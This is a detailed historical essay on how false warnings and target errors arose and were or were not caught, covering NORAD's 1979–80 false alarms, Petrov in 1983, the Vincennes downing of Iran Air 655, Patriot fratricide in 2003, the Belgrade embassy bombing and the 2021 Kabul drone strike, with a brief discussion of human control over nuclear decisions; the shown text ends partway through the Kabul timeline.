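On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow reached the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo. Odom (1979) forwarded the memo to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*.

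Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensors didn't match the display. The display had more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed nothing, though both were working. A Pentagon operations officer convened the second-level conference, which judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, apparently counting to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

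By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown wrote much closer to the event, though he also had a reason to be reassuring.

The scenario simulated a mass attack, so knowing what an attack should look like was little help at first. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise it as false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* partly credits the low tension between Washington and Moscow, which made people sceptical from the start, but also notes that the radar sites reported no attack.

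Brown assured Carter that the failure could not happen again because connecting the test computer without advance coordination and warning was now banned. Four months later, test data twice entered the system as real, according to *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980). In one case an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors immediately, largely because they knew that tests were under way. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the November failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

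### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

NORAD's own screen received its data by another route. It never showed the false missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. NORAD also had no display of the data it was sending to everyone else. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised an alert.

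The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time. The timeline below draws on Brown's memo, the senators' report and a military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The analyst Pavel Podvig pieced these records together on his research site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Some times are approximate.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
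| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
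| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a first-level conference; soon the screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have all already landed |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon duty officer moves to a second-level conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
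| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told the senators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. They gave one reason that depended on the sensors, which showed nothing, and two that did not: the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

Accounts differ on why the alert lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon officer called the second conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since the conference set off further alert measures, including the Pacific aircraft's launch. He argues that officers kept following their checklists after the evidence should have ended the matter. Even a check that quickly produces the right answer can have little effect if the procedure doesn't require anyone to stop.

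On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warning recurred. SAC again sent crews to their aircraft. NORAD rejected the warning in less than four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

Afterwards NORAD removed the missile numbers from the filler message and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of attack. The new orders required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first.

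Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war. In 1985 GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both conclusions can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of sending it to attack. GAO also put the cost of the fixes at more than $16 million and found that false events were still occurring.

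### September 1983: Petrov decides before the radar can

The public record of the Soviet alarm is thinner and relies heavily on interviews the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, gave years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. By his account, Petrov told his superiors within about five minutes that it was a false alarm.

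Soviet radars could not yet confirm or refute the warning, because missiles launched from the United States would still have been below their horizon. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He later said he had never been certain that the alarm was false. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

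The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov, the officer who doubted the warning, with stopping a Soviet launch alone. That probably overstates his role, because he could not order a launch himself and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported the attack as real.

Radar could have exposed this error, because nothing was following a missile's path towards Moscow. Petrov instead relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start. This check was independent of the satellites and immediately available, but it wasn't very reliable. It could have led him to dismiss a real attack by five missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, and it would have wrongly suggested that the false alarm of November 1979 was real, because that alarm showed an enormous attack.

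Political tension also affects this reasoning. The US officers of 1979 could doubt the warning partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The same article quotes a declassified US review that found Washington might have put those relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983. A second physical sensor is most valuable in a crisis, when officers have more reason to believe a false warning.

### What the second sensor costs

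A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), US satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. Waiting for the radars used up 10 to 15 minutes. The remaining 15 minutes had to cover the assessment, the call to the president, the decision and the transmission of orders. Brzezinski believed a president would have only three to seven minutes to decide.

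That estimate comes from an account of a 3 a.m. call in which Brzezinski was told first of about 250 missiles, then of 2,200. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, linked the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the missile count fit June better, although Gates's mention of an exercise tape fits November.

Submarine-launched missiles leave even less time. After the false alarm of October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). At such short range, waiting for another sensor could use up most of the decision time.

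How much the delay matters depends on the war plan, so governments create part of the time pressure themselves. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for radar, or even for the first explosion, and still retaliate, but one that plans to launch its missiles before they can be destroyed has to decide sooner. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, argued that US planners weakened the safeguard of confirmation in the late 1970s when they made launching under attack an established option.

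SAC made waiting for confirmation less risky by taking reversible steps on weak evidence. Crews could start their engines after one warning and shut them down if the second sensor showed nothing. However, the Soviet Union might have detected these preparations and mistaken them for the start of an attack. When reporters asked about a chain reaction of alerts, a US defense official could only say he hoped the Soviets had similar safeguards.

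Two sensors also can't reveal what a missile is for. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise included a real launch whose possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. More evidence of the launch would not have shown whether it was an attack. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles' impact points turned out to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, in War on the Rocks, points out that tracking a missile doesn't establish that its warhead is nuclear either.

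### Why the rule suits nuclear warning better than ordinary targeting

Warning officers handle few serious cases. In 1979 there were 78 conferences about possible threats, an average of one every five days, a tiny fraction of the pace of US strikes at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. Governments have also spent decades building sensors for this one task. Most commanders have to divide drones and analysts among many targets, and they may have no second sensor free.

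Whether a second kind of sensor helps also depends on the claim. A missile launch produces heat and a moving object, so infrared and radar can both test whether it happened. But a rocket store and a grain store may look the same to both, so the two sensors could confirm that a walled compound exists at the reported coordinates without showing what it contains. An independent check of the contents might have to come from a recent business record or someone who has been inside.

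A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, which justifies expensive sensors and a strong presumption against acting on only one of them. Commanders are less willing to delay air strikes because a mistaken one usually kills far fewer people, although there is usually time to check when the target is a fixed building.

Not all nuclear powers have two reliable kinds of sensor. Shipler (2022) reported that Russia lacked adequate satellite coverage to supplement its radars. China has built both kinds of sensor, but the Jamestown Foundation warns that the Chinese military's emphasis on speed and on fusing data from several sources compromises the two-sensor check. If software combines a satellite signal and a radar track into one threat score, an approver who sees only the score can't tell whether the sensors agreed.

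### Commitments on human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is political rather than legally binding, and it neither defines human control nor provides for inspections. As of 2026, neither government is known to have withdrawn it. Russia was not a party to it.

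Congress adopted a related policy in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. Under this policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The provision apparently still stands in 2026, but as a statement of policy rather than a ban with penalties. A stricter 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

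The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but machines also shape the information behind that decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the US nuclear command network contains more than 200 separate systems. In June 1980, people made every decision to raise or end the alert, but false warnings caused by a faulty chip still led them to send crews to their bombers twice in four days.

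Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD's staff didn't know how the system had reached its conclusion. In 1980, officers could at least compare NORAD's analysis with data from the satellites and radars. Neither the US-China statement nor the 2025 act requires governments to preserve direct access to that data.

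## Air defence: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had tracked the aircraft correctly, but crew members gave the captain incorrect information about it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their software had classified them as enemy missiles. The crews had a few minutes at most to decide, less than the nuclear warning officers had, and they had reason to think that waiting could kill them.

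### Why waiting looked deadly in the Gulf

The United States began escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. On 17 May that year an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Revised rules of engagement then made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists the attack on the Stark among the reasons the Vincennes fired.

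By July 1988 Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Ships had standing instructions to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain who judged an aircraft's behaviour hostile could therefore fire without knowing what it was.

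### Seven minutes on 3 July

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, displays and weapons, saved its data to tape, so Fogarty's team could compare the recorded track with what the crew said. Distances below are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
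|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 900 feet, 47 miles away | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | About 4,000 feet, 40 miles | Sent the first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | Reported a military identification code linked to F-14s |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | Told the task force commander that they meant to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Held fire on the captain's decision |
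| 10:23 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Began reporting a descent late in this minute |
| 10:24:05 | About 12,400 feet, just under 12 miles | The captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles | Launched the first of two missiles |
| 10:24:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles | The first missile hit |

Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

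The first false report concerned the aircraft's identity. Under a system called IFF (identification, friend or foe), an aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded radio query. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, but the ship's identification supervisor announced a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used.

The supervisor probably did see a military (Mode II) reply. He had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but his query device stayed set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because operators had to move its range setting by hand. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor had attached a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft, so authenticating the reply would not have exposed the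 mistake. The main Aegis system, which matched replies to individual tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

The false report about altitude is harder to explain. Rogers received accurate figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on information about air contacts, reported that the aircraft was descending. The ship's message after the shooting gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and falling, and its speed as 445 knots. The tapes recorded it above 12,000 feet and still climbing, at about 380 knots.

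The airliner's height as measured by the Vincennes' radar agreed with the height its own transponder reported. The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw it climb. One man on the Vincennes remembered reading 7,800 feet on his console. The airliner passed through that height while falling towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

### How expectation may have changed the reports

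Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening may reject information that doesn't fit, or unconsciously distort it until it does. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was ignoring warnings and closing on the ship, and an attacking fighter might well dive. He also thought the officer supervising the air picture was weak, so he used every gap on the command circuit to give his own updates, and was reportedly yelling by the end.

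This is plausible but unproven. Fogarty also offered a more mundane explanation, that the coordinator confused altitude with range on his screen, or called out only the range and listeners took the falling numbers for altitude.

Three other members of the crew supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it from the coordinator over the voice circuit, they were repeating the same error, and Rogers had no additional evidence of a descent.

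An anti-air warfare coordinator on the ship normally assessed such reports. For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had given much of that job to a more experienced officer beside him, who also handled the radio link to the task force. A less experienced officer took the coordinator's seat. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, concluded that this had removed a double check, although he thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen it.

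The experienced officer told Rogers, as a fact, that the aircraft was descending. According to Crist, a quick look at the officer's own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens that the senior officers shared could not display altitude, so the contradiction was easy to miss, but the officer was responsible for the air picture and could have checked the altitude himself. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

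At 380 knots the airliner took more than nine seconds to cover each mile. Rogers wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles, and he had over a mile left when he turned the key. Looking at the console would have taken perhaps two seconds, so there was time to do it before firing.

### Tests that an airliner could not pass

Much of the other evidence against Flight 655 would have looked the same for any airliner. The flight did not answer the ship's warnings, but about half of them were sent on a military frequency, and the task force's briefing told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The rest were sent on the international distress frequency, which the pilots probably weren't listening to because they were busy climbing and talking to air traffic control. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

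Rogers ordered his crew to aim a fire-control radar at the aircraft. This might have made a fighter turn away, but an airliner normally cannot detect such a radar. The tapes also suggest that the crew did not complete the button sequence until after he had turned the firing key.

The airliner was inside its assigned 20-mile-wide air corridor, but Rogers gave this little weight because it was three or four miles off the centreline and he believed that commercial aircraft normally kept to the middle. Crowe added in his review that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in a corridor if that confused its target. Standing orders also warned that a suicide attacker would probably look normal until the last moment. Crowe defended Rogers's suspicion because proof of innocence never came, but if an attacker would also behave normally, it is hard to see what could have proved the aircraft innocent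 in time. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, which made the false altitude report especially damaging.

Two men on the nearby Sides judged the aircraft to be a pilgrimage flight, and their captain decided it was no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship. Nobody told Rogers about either conclusion. One officer on the Vincennes did jump up and suggest that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

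The task force commander had agreed that the Vincennes could fire if it first warned the aircraft. But his headquarters had no usable live data link, so he relied on the ship's reports, and his approval added no new information about the target. Air traffic controllers could have identified the flight, but each US ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civilian frequencies. The ships kept that radio on the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour.

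### What the reviewers and critics disputed

Crist thought the false altitude report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked from that range and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. Fogarty listed 16 factors behind the decision to fire, but wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The tapes cannot settle the argument, partly because they did not record what Rogers and his senior air officer did at their consoles.

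Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies Commander Lustig as the officer criticised for inadequately verifying what he told the captain. The US Department of Defense directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure, but the recipient's name is redacted in the released memo. The reviewers reasoned that a captain has to rely on his team in battle. That is fair to Rogers, but it makes his adviser's lack of checking more important.

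The false details also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points.

The inquiry's data are more reliable than its judgments about blame, because Fogarty worked for Crist, whose command included the ships. Iran maintains that the United States shot the plane down recklessly, and Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655* reports that some analysts blame Rogers's aggressiveness while others point to wider failures aboard. The inquiry found that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. Fighting so close to a busy airfield also left Rogers less time to identify any aircraft that took off from it.

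### The Patriot batteries: a false label on the screen

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot batteries' job was to intercept ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, called their missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the other probably did.

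At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules but had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile.

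The operators saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming towards them, and the object did not answer an IFF query. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Checking the display again would not have revealed the error, because it showed the same false classification.

In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The Defense Science Board's public summary says that one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was taken for an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 was presumably taken for a ballistic missile. The summary does not describe what the crew that fired on the F/A-18 saw or how long they had to decide, and the full report is secret.

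The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado partly because of settings chosen before the battle. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) quotes Caplin on the Patriot's "wide classification criteria". Wide criteria make the software less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one. Whatever check comes next then has more false alarms to catch.

IFF should have provided that check, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer a query, just as a missile doesn't. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, although it appeared normal to the crew. The Defense Science Board also found that Mode IV, the encrypted military version of IFF, performed "very poorly" throughout the campaign.

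Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a rare error could kill someone. Suppose the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, or about four times in all. If IFF cleared 95% of those aircraft, there would be about 0.2 mistaken engagements on average. If it cleared half, there would be about two. These rates are invented, but they show how much the software depended on IFF, which worked badly.

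Friendly sorties outnumbered the nine ballistic missiles that the batteries engaged by more than 4,000 to 1. The batteries' automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack, in which operators might not have time to examine each track, but poorly suited to this war. Two of the 11 targets in the board's account (18%) were friendly aircraft. The summary includes no real attack by an anti-radiation missile.

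The board found that Patriots, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks. Even a battery's link to its battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. FlightGlobal reports that the battery that hit the Tornado was in autonomous mode because of its communications equipment. Here, "autonomous" means that a battery is working apart from its headquarters, not necessarily that software is firing without a person's approval.

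The operators had also learned to trust the software. Their trust resembles automation bias, but it would be unfair to treat it only as a personal weakness, because the training and procedures encouraged it. The board recommended more operator control, along with new displays, software and training.

In a third incident, a US fighter bombed a Patriot battery's radar after the battery mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The battery's misidentification of the fighter had apparently given the pilot evidence of an attack.

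### Checks to prepare before the alarm

On the Vincennes, crew members gave the captain false information while the computer had the right figures, so more human control would not have been enough. The computer's display could serve as an independent check on the crew. The Patriot operators needed information from outside the system that had produced the false label, such as another radar's track or the planned route of a returning aircraft. In both cases, someone had to make the check possible before the crew had only a minute left.

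| Check | Rough time needed during an alarm | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a spoken report with the recorded altitude | A few seconds | A clear display and an officer assigned to compare them |
| Ask another ship or battery what it sees | 10 to 20 seconds | A working data link and an open voice channel |
| Ask air traffic control about a flight | About a minute | A separate radio already on the right frequency |
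| Rule out weapons the enemy doesn't have | None | Classification settings suited to that enemy |
| Recognise friendly aircraft with failed IFF | Seconds | Agreed return routes that the battery can see |

The times are estimates, but the inquiries proposed several of the preparations. Fogarty recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens and to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted a senior air officer to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the tactical picture just before firing. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

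An air corridor protects an aircraft only if crews treat the aircraft's position in it as evidence that it isn't hostile. Flight 655 was in a corridor, but that made little difference. An enemy could also learn a fixed route and use it, so planners might need to change the routes and combine them with other signs. A crew that has to weigh this evidence during an attack will probably rely on the label already on the screen.

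Crews also need practice with aircraft they should not fire on. Fogarty suggested making some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the proper transponder codes. An exercise in which every approaching object is an enemy rewards shooting quickly and never tests whether the crew can hold fire.

Exercises help only if someone acts on the results. Many exercises before the war had already shown that Mode IV performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

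## Belgrade in 1999 and Kabul in 2021: strikes that passed several reviews

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had a few minutes at most to check a target. In May 1999 US officials had about three weeks to check a building in Belgrade, which turned out to be the Chinese embassy. In August 2021 a US drone team watched a car in Kabul for eight hours before killing an aid worker and nine members of his family. Several people reviewed the target in each case, but in Belgrade they relied on the same faulty data, and in Kabul they shared the same mistaken belief about what they were watching.

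### Belgrade: the wrong building on the map

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 in response to the Yugoslav government's repression in Kosovo. On the night of 7 May, a US B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to a congressional committee that July, in testimony published as the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

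The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. The CIA had nominated it and assembled the evidence itself, which it didn't normally do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), the agency picked no other target in the campaign. FAIR, a US group that monitors the media, cites a New York Times account that the proposal came from a small CIA office concerned with the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That office had no expertise in targeting or the Balkans.

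The CIA knew the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the directorate or showed the embassy's current location. The officer estimated the directorate's position using *intersection* and *resection*, which soldiers learn for navigating on land.

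In intersection, a soldier locates a distant object by taking compass bearings on it from two known points and marking where the lines cross on a map. In resection, the soldier uses bearings on known landmarks to find their own position. A bearing that is off by three degrees misplaces an object five kilometres away by about 260 metres. A patrol can correct that error as it gets closer, unlike a bomb aimed at coordinates. Tenet didn't explain how the officer applied these techniques to a street address, but he said they should never be used for aerial targeting. The officer's estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

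### How the reviews missed it

Reviewers then had several chances to find the mistake.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Three CIA meetings | The nomination | Nobody explained or questioned how the officer had located the building |
| US European Command and the Joint Staff | Whether the coordinates on the target sheet matched a database | An analyst at the US mapping agency had put the information into that database, which made the check circular |
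| Estimate of harm to civilians | Whether databases listed any sensitive sites nearby | They listed the embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away |
| Satellite imagery | Whether the building looked like an embassy | The images showed no flags, seals or clear markings |

The CIA's target folder did not say that the location was an estimate, so the military reviewers assumed it was accurate. By then, Tenet said, the mistake had taken on "the mantle of fact". His first lesson was that people nominating a target in a city should state how sure they are of its location and how they worked it out. Even reviewers who knew nothing about Belgrade could then have seen that the location was one officer's estimate.

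The search for sensitive sites was a better check than the comparison of coordinates because it used other data and could have exposed the error. If a database had listed the embassy correctly, reviewers would have noticed that their target was at the same location. But several intelligence and military databases all had the embassy's old address, so consulting more of them didn't help, because a second or third confirmation is almost worthless when the sources share an error.

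US officials had visited the new embassy, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that analysts built these databases to record targets, so most foreign embassies got little attention, and that updating the databases was often the first work cut when resources were tight. A no-strike check therefore depended on records that staff had little incentive to maintain. The same weakness mattered again in 2026, when US forces relied on an old database entry and struck a school in Minab.

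In the CIA's defence, Tenet said nobody assembling a folder on a procurement office would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was. That is probably true, but they could have asked what stood at the coordinates. Someone who had visited the embassy might have recognised the building from a photograph without relying on the old maps or the databases.

### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. He came across the nomination by chance and remembered information from a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he called the officer responsible for the target at the military task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but he didn't yet know that the directorate was on the target list, and he left for a training course without passing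 the information on.

He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the strike was planned for that night. He couldn't reach the officer he had spoken to before, and another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. Accounts of that call differ. According to Tenet, the caller tried to say that the building might not be the headquarters. The staff in Europe thought he meant that it was a legitimate target belonging to the directorate even if it wasn't the headquarters. Senior managers who might have stopped the strike never heard about the problem.

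The officer had independent evidence, but no procedure required the strike to be delayed because of his doubt. He didn't suspect an embassy, but he had good reason to think the building was the wrong one, which meant nobody knew what the bomb would hit. An office block would still have been there the next night, so waiting would have done very little harm. His doubt may not have triggered the legal duty to call off an attack, but it was a strong reason to verify the location again.

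Tenet promised faster database updates and said agencies would report whenever an embassy moved. He also said the United States would ask other governments to help locate their facilities in future wars. This last measure is the most independent check, since a government knows where its own embassy is, but it doesn't protect a building if nobody thinks to ask the owner.

### China's rejection and the tribunal's review

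US diplomats gave China much the same explanation on 17 June 1999, in a presentation reproduced in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999). China's government called the explanation unconvincing and refused to accept that the bombing was a mistake. The New York Times' foreign editor told FAIR that Chinese suspicion was understandable because the CIA's explanation was "bizarre".

If the attack was deliberate, the case is not evidence of how reviews fail. Tenet had a motive to blame incompetence, because incompetence would be embarrassing but far less damaging than an intentional attack on an embassy. However, no public evidence has proved that anyone chose the embassy on purpose, and the failures he described are ordinary. Offices often let records go out of date and pass on estimates without labelling them as estimates.

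In 2000 the committee reviewing NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal also treated the attack as a mistake. The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* called the embassy a civilian object but advised against investigating the bombing as a crime. The committee didn't hold the aircrew responsible for being given the wrong target, and it thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency's officials had given them wrong information. According to Amnesty International, the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the committee's advice not to open a criminal investigation into any part of the campaign.

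That is a defensible view of criminal guilt, since a commander who honestly relies on a mistaken report may not even be negligent. But the same committee expected commanders to have an effective system for evaluating intelligence. The CIA made the original mistake, but military staff at European Command and the Joint Staff reviewed the target and found nothing wrong. If wrong information from another agency always excused the commander, the duty to evaluate it would mean little.

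The ICTY committee noted that the United States had agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the families of those killed or injured, and that the CIA had dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

### Kabul: eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, during the US evacuation from Kabul airport, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. US forces were due to leave within days and expected another attack. In the 36 hours before the drone strike of 29 August, they received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted. They were repeatedly told that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

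General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, described the surveillance at a press briefing on 17 September 2021. Up to six drones were watching a compound, "point one" on his map, that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m., and the drones followed it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. The table sets McKenzie's timeline beside the innocent explanations given in *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a Just Security article by a former US official.

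| Local time | What the team saw | What the team took it to mean | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at point one and its occupants collect a bag | The expected car at an ISIS-K site, with a bag like the one used in the airport bombing | Ahmadi's boss handed him a laptop bag |
| 9:35 | Three men enter a building at another compound | Another stop by a suspect car | They had arrived at the aid organisation's office |
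| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | Consistent with a report, received at about that time, of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies | They were still at the office |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | The car returns to the office and men load its trunk | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a compound 3 km from the airport and a man approaches it | An accomplice, and a car bomb within easy reach of the airport | Ahmadi was home and the man was his cousin, a former US military contractor |

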